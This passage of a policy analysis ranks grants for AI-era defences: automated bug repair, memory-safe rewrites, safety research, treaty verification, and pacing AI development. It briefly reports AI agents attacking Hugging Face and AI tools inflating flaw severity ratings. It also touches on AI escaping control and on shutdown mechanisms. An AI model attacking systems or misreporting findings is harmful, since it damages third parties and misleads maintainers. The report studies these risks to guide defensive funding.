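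Anthropic had a fair excuse in May, because maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, but that excuse was much weaker by November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* gives these figures from an analysis of Anthropic's dashboard and public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck.

| Stage | Findings |
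|---|---|
| Claimed on the dashboard | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, but duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Listed and not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported, but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The fixes amount to about 0.6% of everything claimed, or 4% of the distinct flaws in the ledger. The true number of fixes is probably higher. In September, Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* counted 202 in the ledger when the dashboard showed 421. Maintainers would need 13 years to clear the 4,866 reported flaws at the ledger's average rate of 31 fixes a month, and almost five years at the dashboard's rate of about 84. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws matter, so it has an interest in showing that long lists are a poor guide, but these figures come from Anthropic's own records.

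Daybreak's most striking result concerns the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws, each of which could let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 per flaw. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that 61 of the flaws were already patched when the analysis ended and patches for another 43 were in staging. About nine in ten of the flaws had not reached either stage.

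Outside checks have found very different levels of accuracy. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review by ENISA and CERT-EU, the EU institutions' security team, that used models from OpenAI and others on 27 software projects. Maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed. But Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, analysed 34 reports from Glasswing and found that 19 weren't security flaws. His experience may be worse than most, since years of scrutiny may have left few easy flaws in curl, but it still shows why a funder shouldn't measure results by the number of reports.

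Severity ratings need the same caution. Among findings for which Garrity could compare Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

### Is the limit finding flaws or repairing them?

Progress in securing most open-source software is now limited by how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch the flaws AI finds, as Anthropic concluded in May. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security messages a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Anthropic has since said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it will move its support towards fixing flaws and installing patches.

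Suppose a project can check 100 reports a month, repair 40 flaws and get 30 of the repairs installed. Better search tools and faster patch writing won't protect any more users until installation speeds up. Installation is slow in practice. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) describes an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that, among flaws that attackers exploit, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year.

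Organisations that own their code can patch it much faster. Customers of Anthropic's scanning tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Well-staffed open-source projects may be catching up. In May, Linux's creator Linus Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". In November he wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*).

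Stopping the search would be a mistake, though. Echo, a security company, ran three leading models on the same three open-source projects and found 121 distinct potential issues. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that all three models found only one of these issues, while 20 were found by two models each and 100 by one model each. If the models found similar numbers of issues, each found about 48 and shared about eight with each of the others. A defender who used one model would then miss about five-sixths of what an attacker with a different model could find, and a defender who used two would miss about 70% of what an attacker with the third could find.

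This seems to conflict with Torvalds's complaint that researchers kept reporting the same kernel flaws, but he blamed the duplicates on people using the same tools. Defenders should therefore search with different models and compare results before reporting flaws to a maintainer.

RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) considers organisations such as power and water suppliers, many of which depend on ageing software. Drawing on discussions with more than two dozen experts, it proposes a series of technical meetings in cycles of four to six weeks. Participants would review what Glasswing, Daybreak and similar programmes have found, then write practical guidance for operators who want to start using AI to assess their software.

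Many of these operators haven't begun to search, so finding flaws may still be their first obstacle. But an operator who finds 500 flaws and can't take the control system offline to fix them is only slightly better off. Each cycle would do more good if it produced some repaired systems as well as guidance, and if the next cycle began with whatever had prevented the other repairs.

The foundation should leave the cheapest parts of repair to others. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support over six months (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*). At least five industry projects and coalitions to help open-source maintainers appeared within about two months in mid-2026. A $5 million grant would add little to this supply of AI, but it could pay maintainers of neglected projects to review patches, fund automatic tests that catch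 bad patches, or help hospitals install good ones.

Funders should put money first into fixing the security flaws that attackers are likely to use. VulnCheck traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and confirmed attacks on only 14 of them. The real number is higher because some attacks go unnoticed, but a programme that fixed the most exposed 10% of flaws could easily prevent more harm than one that fixed a random half.

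### Rewriting code in safer languages

Writing software in a *memory-safe* programming language prevents a whole class of flaws, whereas repair removes them one at a time. Older languages such as C let a faulty program read or overwrite parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. Rust and other memory-safe languages block most of these mistakes automatically. Microsoft and Google's Chrome team have each traced about 70% of their serious security flaws to memory errors.

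Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a program with ten flaws, where attackers and defenders each put in two units of effort. Rewriting the program to remove seven of the flaws cuts the expected number of zero-days from 1.6 to 0.67, even assuming that attackers find the remaining flaws just as easily. Doubling the defender's effort would reduce the number by less.

The best real example of a shift to memory-safe languages is Android, Google's phone operating system. Memory errors fell from 76% of its security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as Google wrote more of its new code in these languages. Google largely left the old code alone, so this is better evidence for writing new software in memory-safe languages than for rewriting existing software.

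A rewrite also leaves other kinds of flaw untouched and can introduce new ones. The most serious flaw that ENISA found with OpenAI's help was that a program didn't check whether somebody had already used an account-recovery link, which would be just as dangerous in Rust. AI could make the translation much easier, but the maintainers who are struggling to review patches would then have to review entire programs. The foundation should start with small components that process data from strangers, such as the decoder in a widely used version of Java where researchers recently found a memory flaw.

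### Safety research and its spillovers

Research that makes AI systems more reliable is a safety technology. Developers often have a commercial reason to adopt it, because customers prefer reliable products. But because it makes AI more commercially valuable, it can also speed up AI development.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that would be rated highly. Paul Christiano and other researchers worked on it partly to make AI follow human intentions. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. Later that year, the company used the method in ChatGPT, whose success set off a rush of investment. Critics argue that a safety method made AI profitable sooner and left less time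 to solve the harder safety problems.

Christiano replied in 2023 that the effect on timing was small. He argued that simpler methods already worked nearly as well, and that companies would soon have found ways to make their models useful without his work. He also thought that researchers needed basic solutions before they could study harder problems. On this view, holding the method back would mainly have delayed progress, which would then have come in a sudden jump.

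The two sides agree that the method made models more useful, but disagree about how much safety researchers sped this up. ChatGPT's success can't settle the question, because it shows that the method was valuable but not when somebody else would have used it. Christiano may be biased towards his own work, but his point about other developers is strong, because companies had an obvious incentive to use the method. That incentive is also a reason for the foundation not to fund similar work now. If a method makes a product much better, companies will fund it anyway, so a grant gains little time for safety and may still speed up AI.

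A rough test for spillover is to compare how far a project advances safety research with how much sooner it brings powerful AI. Suppose a project puts safety research six months ahead and brings powerful AI forward by two months. If safety research otherwise advances at a steady rate, it will be four months further along when the AI arrives than it would have been without the project. If the project instead brings AI forward by eight months, safety research will be two months behind where it would have been.

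Nobody can measure those months directly, but researchers can check for one warning sign, which is that a new safety method also raises the model's general ability. They can train two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and give both a safety test and a broad set of ordinary tasks. A method with low spillover improves the safety score and leaves the other scores about the same. The safety test also needs checking, because Richard Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks closely track general ability. A higher score on one of those may only mean that the model is more capable.

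This comparison would miss a method that adds no ability but makes a product easier to sell. A funder should therefore also ask whether an AI company would pay for the work just to improve its product. Removing a model's knowledge of how to make pathogens should pass both tests. Training a model to follow long instructions more faithfully would probably fail both, even if the researchers care only about safety.

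Automated safety research is the hardest case. Forethought argues that it could determine whether safety methods keep up with AI, provided people automate it early enough relative to capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful. But a system that can design and run safety experiments can probably do capabilities research too. The foundation can limit this spillover by paying for tests of whether safety results are correct and leaving general research agents to the companies already building them.

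### Verifying agreements between rivals

Two countries may both want to limit dangerous AI work, perhaps by pacing its development, but refuse to sign an agreement because neither can tell whether the other is cheating. Verification technology is meant to let each side check the other's compliance without learning its secrets. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on this technology, and Forethought suggests that AI systems could serve as arms inspectors, since people might be able to trust them not to leak what they see.

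Under one proposed method, developers keep records of what their chips compute and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the record's contents, but inspectors can use it to detect any later change. They then pick some records at random and repeat the computation on equipment both sides trust. If a developer has falsified 1% of its records, checking 30 gives inspectors a 26% chance of catching at least one false record, and checking 300 gives them a 95% chance. The method works only for data centres that inspectors know about. To find a secret one, they would need other evidence, such as chip sales or electricity use.

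The value of verification depends on whether it leads to an agreement that wouldn't otherwise happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals have a 2% chance of reaching a lasting agreement without good verification and a 10% chance with it. If the agreement would remove 30% of the hazard, the technology removes 0.08 × 0.3, or 2.4%, of the hazard on average. That is a small share compared with what a good mask removes, but the hazard could be very large.

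No ordinary customer will pay for this equipment. Both sides would need to test it for years before they trusted it, so a funder who waits for the negotiations to begin will probably be too late. The equipment does little directly to make AI more powerful, but an inspection device with a hidden weakness could help one country spy on another. Forethought also worries that tools for enforcing commitments might let people lock in a choice before they are wise enough to make it. Designs that both sides can examine, and agreements that expire unless renewed, would reduce these dangers.

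### Rating the four candidates

Nearly every entry in this table is a judgement, and the order is for a foundation with tens of millions of dollars.

| Criterion | Automated repair | Memory-safe rewriting | Safety research | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an earlier arrival | High, since attackers already use AI | Moderate, since benefits build up over years | High if powerful AI is near | High if rivals want an agreement |
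| Favours defence | Yes, once users install the patch | Yes, against memory errors | Depends on the method | Yes, if inspections protect secrets |
| Time a foundation could gain | Little on writing patches, more on review and installation | Months to years for small components | Months, where companies won't pay | Possibly years |
| Likely use | Slow in volunteer projects and old systems | Slow, since maintainers must accept new code | Good if it costs developers little | None without an agreement |
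| Spillover | Patches reveal flaws to attackers | Very low | Low to high | Low |
| Order | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Repairing software and rewriting it mostly protect against the same cyberattacks, so the foundation can compare them without estimating how likely those attacks are. Repair should come first because attackers can already exploit existing flaws, and because reviewing and installing patches needs people more than it needs another AI model. Rewriting gives longer-lasting protection, but the foundation would finish only a few components before the period that AI companies predict will be most dangerous.

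Safety research and verification are aimed at more powerful AI, which could do far more damage than ordinary hacking. Verification ranks slightly higher because fewer funders have a reason to pay for it and it's less likely to speed up the development of dangerous AI. The two are close, and an adviser who thinks rivals will never sign an agreement should reverse them. A funder concerned mainly with human extinction should put both ahead of repair, unless it expects an AI catastrophe to begin with cyberattacks.

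Repair's rank is also the most likely to change soon. If fixes really are outpacing new reports in the Linux kernel, and other projects follow, money for reviewing patches will achieve less and rewriting should move up the ranking. The foundation should therefore keep its repair grants short and check each quarter how many users have installed the patches it paid for.

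## When time is short, is it better to speed up defences or slow the danger?

Slowing the danger is more valuable when time is short, because every unfinished defence benefits from the extra time. But slowing AI requires action by governments or large companies, so a foundation with tens of millions of dollars will usually do more good by finishing a defence that is nearly ready.

The criticism of d/acc that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They accepted that 50 years would be long enough to build the defences he wanted, but argued that most wouldn't be ready if AI matched human abilities within three years and far surpassed them three years later. People would then also have to slow the danger, with laws that might upset powerful people.

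### How a deadline changes the ranking

Suppose the arrival of powerful AI brings a single 10% chance of catastrophe if nobody has any defences. The foundation can spend its money in one of three ways:

- **Stockpile:** buy an existing defence that removes 15% of the risk, so that it is ready in year 1 instead of year 3.
- **Research:** develop a better defence that removes 50% of the risk, so that it is ready in year 8 instead of year 14.
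- **Delay:** make the AI arrive a year later.

Three other defences will be ready between years 2 and 5 whatever the foundation does, and each removes another 10% of the risk. Each of the five defences works against a different part of the danger, so their effects add up. The table applies the earlier formula for a one-time danger to these invented numbers. It shows how many percentage points each option takes off the chance of catastrophe if the AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the period.

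| Option | Next 30 years | Next 5 years | Next 5 years, and AI tools halve research time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Research | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One year's delay | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With 30 years to prepare, the research is worth ten times as much as the stockpile. With only five years, the research comes too late to help, and the stockpile is worth six times as much as it is with 30. Delaying the AI is also worth nearly three times as much, because it gives each of the four defences due within five years a better chance of being ready first.

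If AI tools halve the research time, the grant makes the better defence ready in year 4 instead of year 7, and research ranks first again. Delaying the AI's arrival by a year would then also raise the value of the research grant from 1 percentage point to 2, because there would be two possible arrival years, instead of one, in which the defence was ready only because of the grant.

AI can't speed up everything, though. The vaccine that needed three years of research, two years of trials and four years to build a factory would still take 6.3 years if AI made the research ten times faster. A funder with a short deadline should ask which stages of a project AI can shorten, and be sceptical if most of the time goes on trials, construction or persuading people to use the result.

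Nobody knows the deadline, so the foundation has to weigh both cases. If the period is either 5 or 30 years, and AI tools don't help, research is the better grant unless 5 years is more than 60% likely.

The table also makes delay look better than it is, because it assumes that the foundation can pay for a whole year of it. With a five-year deadline, a campaign that cost as much as the stockpile would have to raise the chance of a one-year delay by 67 percentage points to do as much good, which very few campaigns could do. But a government that could impose the delay itself should rank it first or close to first.

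### Buterin's two ways to slow AI

In January 2025, Buterin considered what he would support if the risk from AI were high and the danger perhaps five years away. He is wary of detailed rules because they quickly go out of date. SB-1047, a proposed California law, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then made an excellent model for only $6 million, by Buterin's account. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces, which he thinks are the most likely source of a disaster.

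His first choice is therefore liability, which lets people sue for damage that AI causes. He would hold users mainly responsible, because they decide what to do with the AI, but also the companies that build and run it, because they can afford to pay. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to cause a catastrophe. This would give laboratories and data centres a reason to buy better defences, although it seems harsh on a small hospital that a very capable AI has hacked.

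Liability works badly for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that does $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he wants regulation in addition to liability.

If Buterin became convinced that liability wasn't enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by about 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware, but not ordinary laptops, would contain a trusted chip that shuts it down unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, sign a new permission every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep an army's machines running without letting everyone else's run too.

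This pause button also takes time to build. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every year, all new hardware includes the chip from today, and the old hardware keeps running. The button could cut computing power by 90% only after 3.3 years, and by 99% only after 6.6 years. If powerful AI is three years away, governments would need another way to shut down older data centres.

Buterin calls both measures stopgaps, because he expects laptops to be able to do in about five years what supercomputers do now. He still thinks a pause could be very valuable, since a year of work in "wartime mode" might achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. That comparison is more rhetoric than estimate, but the Covid-19 vaccines show how much faster people can work in an emergency.

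### Which bans have worked?

Sandberg surveys past attempts to restrict technologies and finds three conditions that distinguish the more successful ones. The last column of this table applies those conditions to training the most powerful AI models.

| Condition | Bans tend to work when | Bans tend to fail when | Training powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | It is large, expensive and visible, or the use is obvious | People can work in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor | Favourable, since it needs large data centres |
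| Demand | Few people want the technology | People have strong incentives to get it | Unfavourable |
| Control | One body decides and enforces | There are many regulators, developers or customers | Unfavourable, since several companies and countries compete |

Nuclear weapons are the most relevant example of success in slowing a dangerous technology. Governments couldn't keep the general principles secret, but they could restrict the materials, processes and components. Sandberg adds that this has depended more on political pressure than on law. Human cloning was easier to stop because hardly anyone wanted it. In 1995, countries agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle. Some have since developed lasers that dazzle people, which may partly get round the ban.

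Bans on recreational drugs have clearly failed. After decades of enforcement, people still make and use the drugs widely, and criminals keep inventing new ones and new ways to produce them. The bans mainly affected innovation by drastically reducing scientific research on the drugs. Sandberg thinks bans generally affect research and business more than the technology itself, because researchers usually work openly and companies avoid legal trouble. A badly designed limit on AI could therefore slow careful developers more than reckless ones.

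A model becomes much harder to control once anyone can download it, because people can copy it as easily as they copied encryption software in the 1990s. Governments that want to slow AI should therefore act before a developer releases a dangerous model, while it still depends on a large data centre.

Sandberg concludes that no ban has been completely effective, but even an imperfect ban can gain time for defences. His survey is weaker evidence of how much time bans gain, because he considers whether each ban worked rather than how many years it gained. Some of the successes may also have had little to do with the ban. For example, countries agreed in 1977 not to use weather as a weapon, but nobody has developed militarily useful weather modification anyway.

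### Learning while going slowly

Slowing a technology can also give people time to find out how dangerous it is. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can scale a technology up but not back down. More of the technology either always helps society or always harms it. People learn which is true *by doing*, as the company scales up, and *by waiting*, as time passes. The company is too keen to scale up, because it gets more of the gains than society does or bears less of the harm.

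In a simple two-year example, a technology has a 10% chance of being bad. At full scale, it gives society 10 units of benefit a year if it is good and does 50 units of harm a year if it is bad. The company receives all the benefit but bears only a fifth of the harm. Using the technology at a tenth of full scale for a year reveals whether it is good.

| Plan | Average value to society | Average value to the company |
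|---|---|---|
| Full scale in both years | 8 | 16 |
| A tenth of full scale in year 1, then full scale if it is good | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Wait a year, if waiting reveals the answer | 9 | 9 |
| Wait a year, if waiting reveals nothing, then full scale | 4 | 8 |

The company prefers to go straight to full scale, but society does better if a regulator limits it to a tenth of that scale in the first year. A complete pause is slightly better than the limit if people can learn the answer by waiting. If they can't, the pause wastes a year and they face the same uncertainty afterwards.

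Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the best general policy in their model is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would scale the technology if it controlled it directly. The company can choose any scale below the cap. Since the company is keener than society to scale up, it will stay below the cap only if it has a reason that society would share, such as bad news about the technology that the regulator hasn't seen.

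They prove that, in the model, this policy gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately knows and however strongly it favours scaling up. When the list of possible scales is fixed, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to abandon a rule may behave as if the rule were already gone.

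The model can also include defences. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a bad technology become good over time, as researchers find ways to make it safe, and assume that finding them is no easier at a larger scale. Waiting then has two benefits, but an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy. The model's main weakness is that it has one company and a regulator who can enforce the limit, with no rival country that might ignore it. It also gives no figure for how fast AI should advance.

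People can probably learn more about AI by waiting now than they could in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on training the most powerful models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI, whereas today's models give researchers plenty to study. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, also think the letter was premature, partly because more powerful AI had not caused significant harm. The next month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did little damage, but Amodei fears that a more capable group of agents could do far more.

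### The 2026 debate on pacing AI

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strongest case for stopping in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They doubt that defences can work in every domain where AI might help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction. If there were five such domains and each defence had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 59%. This is a strong objection if one failure would end humanity, but if most attacks would do limited damage, four working defences out of five would still be very useful.

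Barnett and Scher want governments to build and eventually use an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Buterin's pause button could be part of such a system, but he has in mind a pause of a year or two, while they think a halt might have to last for decades. They rate the risk of AI escaping human control as low under a halt and high if governments regulate lightly, though these ratings are their own judgements. They acknowledge that a halt would be hard to achieve and would delay AI's benefits.

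Fist and colleagues were more cautious in August 2026, recommending that the United States prepare to pace AI research but not do so yet. The government would first specify how much automation of AI research would be likely to create severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, it would face incentives to move resources from its riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues argue that pacing research this way will be impossible without preparation now, and that a panicked public might otherwise demand cruder measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

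Amodei called for an actual slowdown a month later, though he made clear that he didn't mean a halt. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

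On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. This is differential technology development within a single company, because safety researchers get the new model before the people who make AI more powerful. Regulators could also block models that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

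Anthropic will start with a wait of 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls this inadequate and compares AI developers to people driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, who need to stop the car rather than slow down a little. He supposes that there might be six more generations of models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely powerful AI. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, six waits of 14 days would gain 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would gain about 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wants. The real gain would be smaller, since companies could keep working with their older models during each wait.

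Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls this delay "very substantial" and that over 100 staff are moving to safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company used the time partly to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. That figure is the company's own and doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it is some evidence that a developer can put a delay to good use.

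A delay by one company may do little to postpone the danger. If a rival is three weeks behind and doesn't slow down, a six-week delay by the leader makes the most powerful AI arrive at most three weeks later. Amodei therefore wants rules that bind every leading developer. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The new Congress will have a Democratic majority, which may improve the chances of a law, but Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Trump could veto it.

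A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further and permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. By Sandberg's conditions, large data centres would help such a ban because they can be inspected, but enormous demand and the need for other countries to cooperate would work against it.

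### When delay costs more than it saves

Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei, for example, hopes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If powerful AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would lead to 10 million more deaths. That equals the expected deaths from a 0.125 percentage point rise in the chance that everyone alive today is killed.

In the earlier example with a five-year deadline, a year's delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.9 percentage points. If that catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay saves 72 million lives on average and is clearly worthwhile. But if the initial risk is 1% instead of 10%, the delay saves only 7.2 million lives, too few to outweigh the harm it does. People who disagree about delay may therefore agree in principle about its benefits and harms, and differ mainly over how dangerous AI is. Someone who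 also counts future generations would accept a delay at a much lower level of risk.

A delay can also let a less careful developer get ahead. Suppose it raises a rival country's chance of building powerful AI first by 10 percentage points, and the rival's AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 10% for the more careful developer's. That adds about 1 percentage point of risk, slightly more than the delay removes. Amodei opposes a full pause partly for this reason, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to combine pacing with tighter controls on chips going to China.

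*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* includes the reply that the American lead is large enough to make this worry manageable. If so, the United States could use some of its lead to slow down alone, but only until China came close to catching up. For a longer delay, both countries would have to slow down together, which would depend on the verification technology the foundation has already considered funding.
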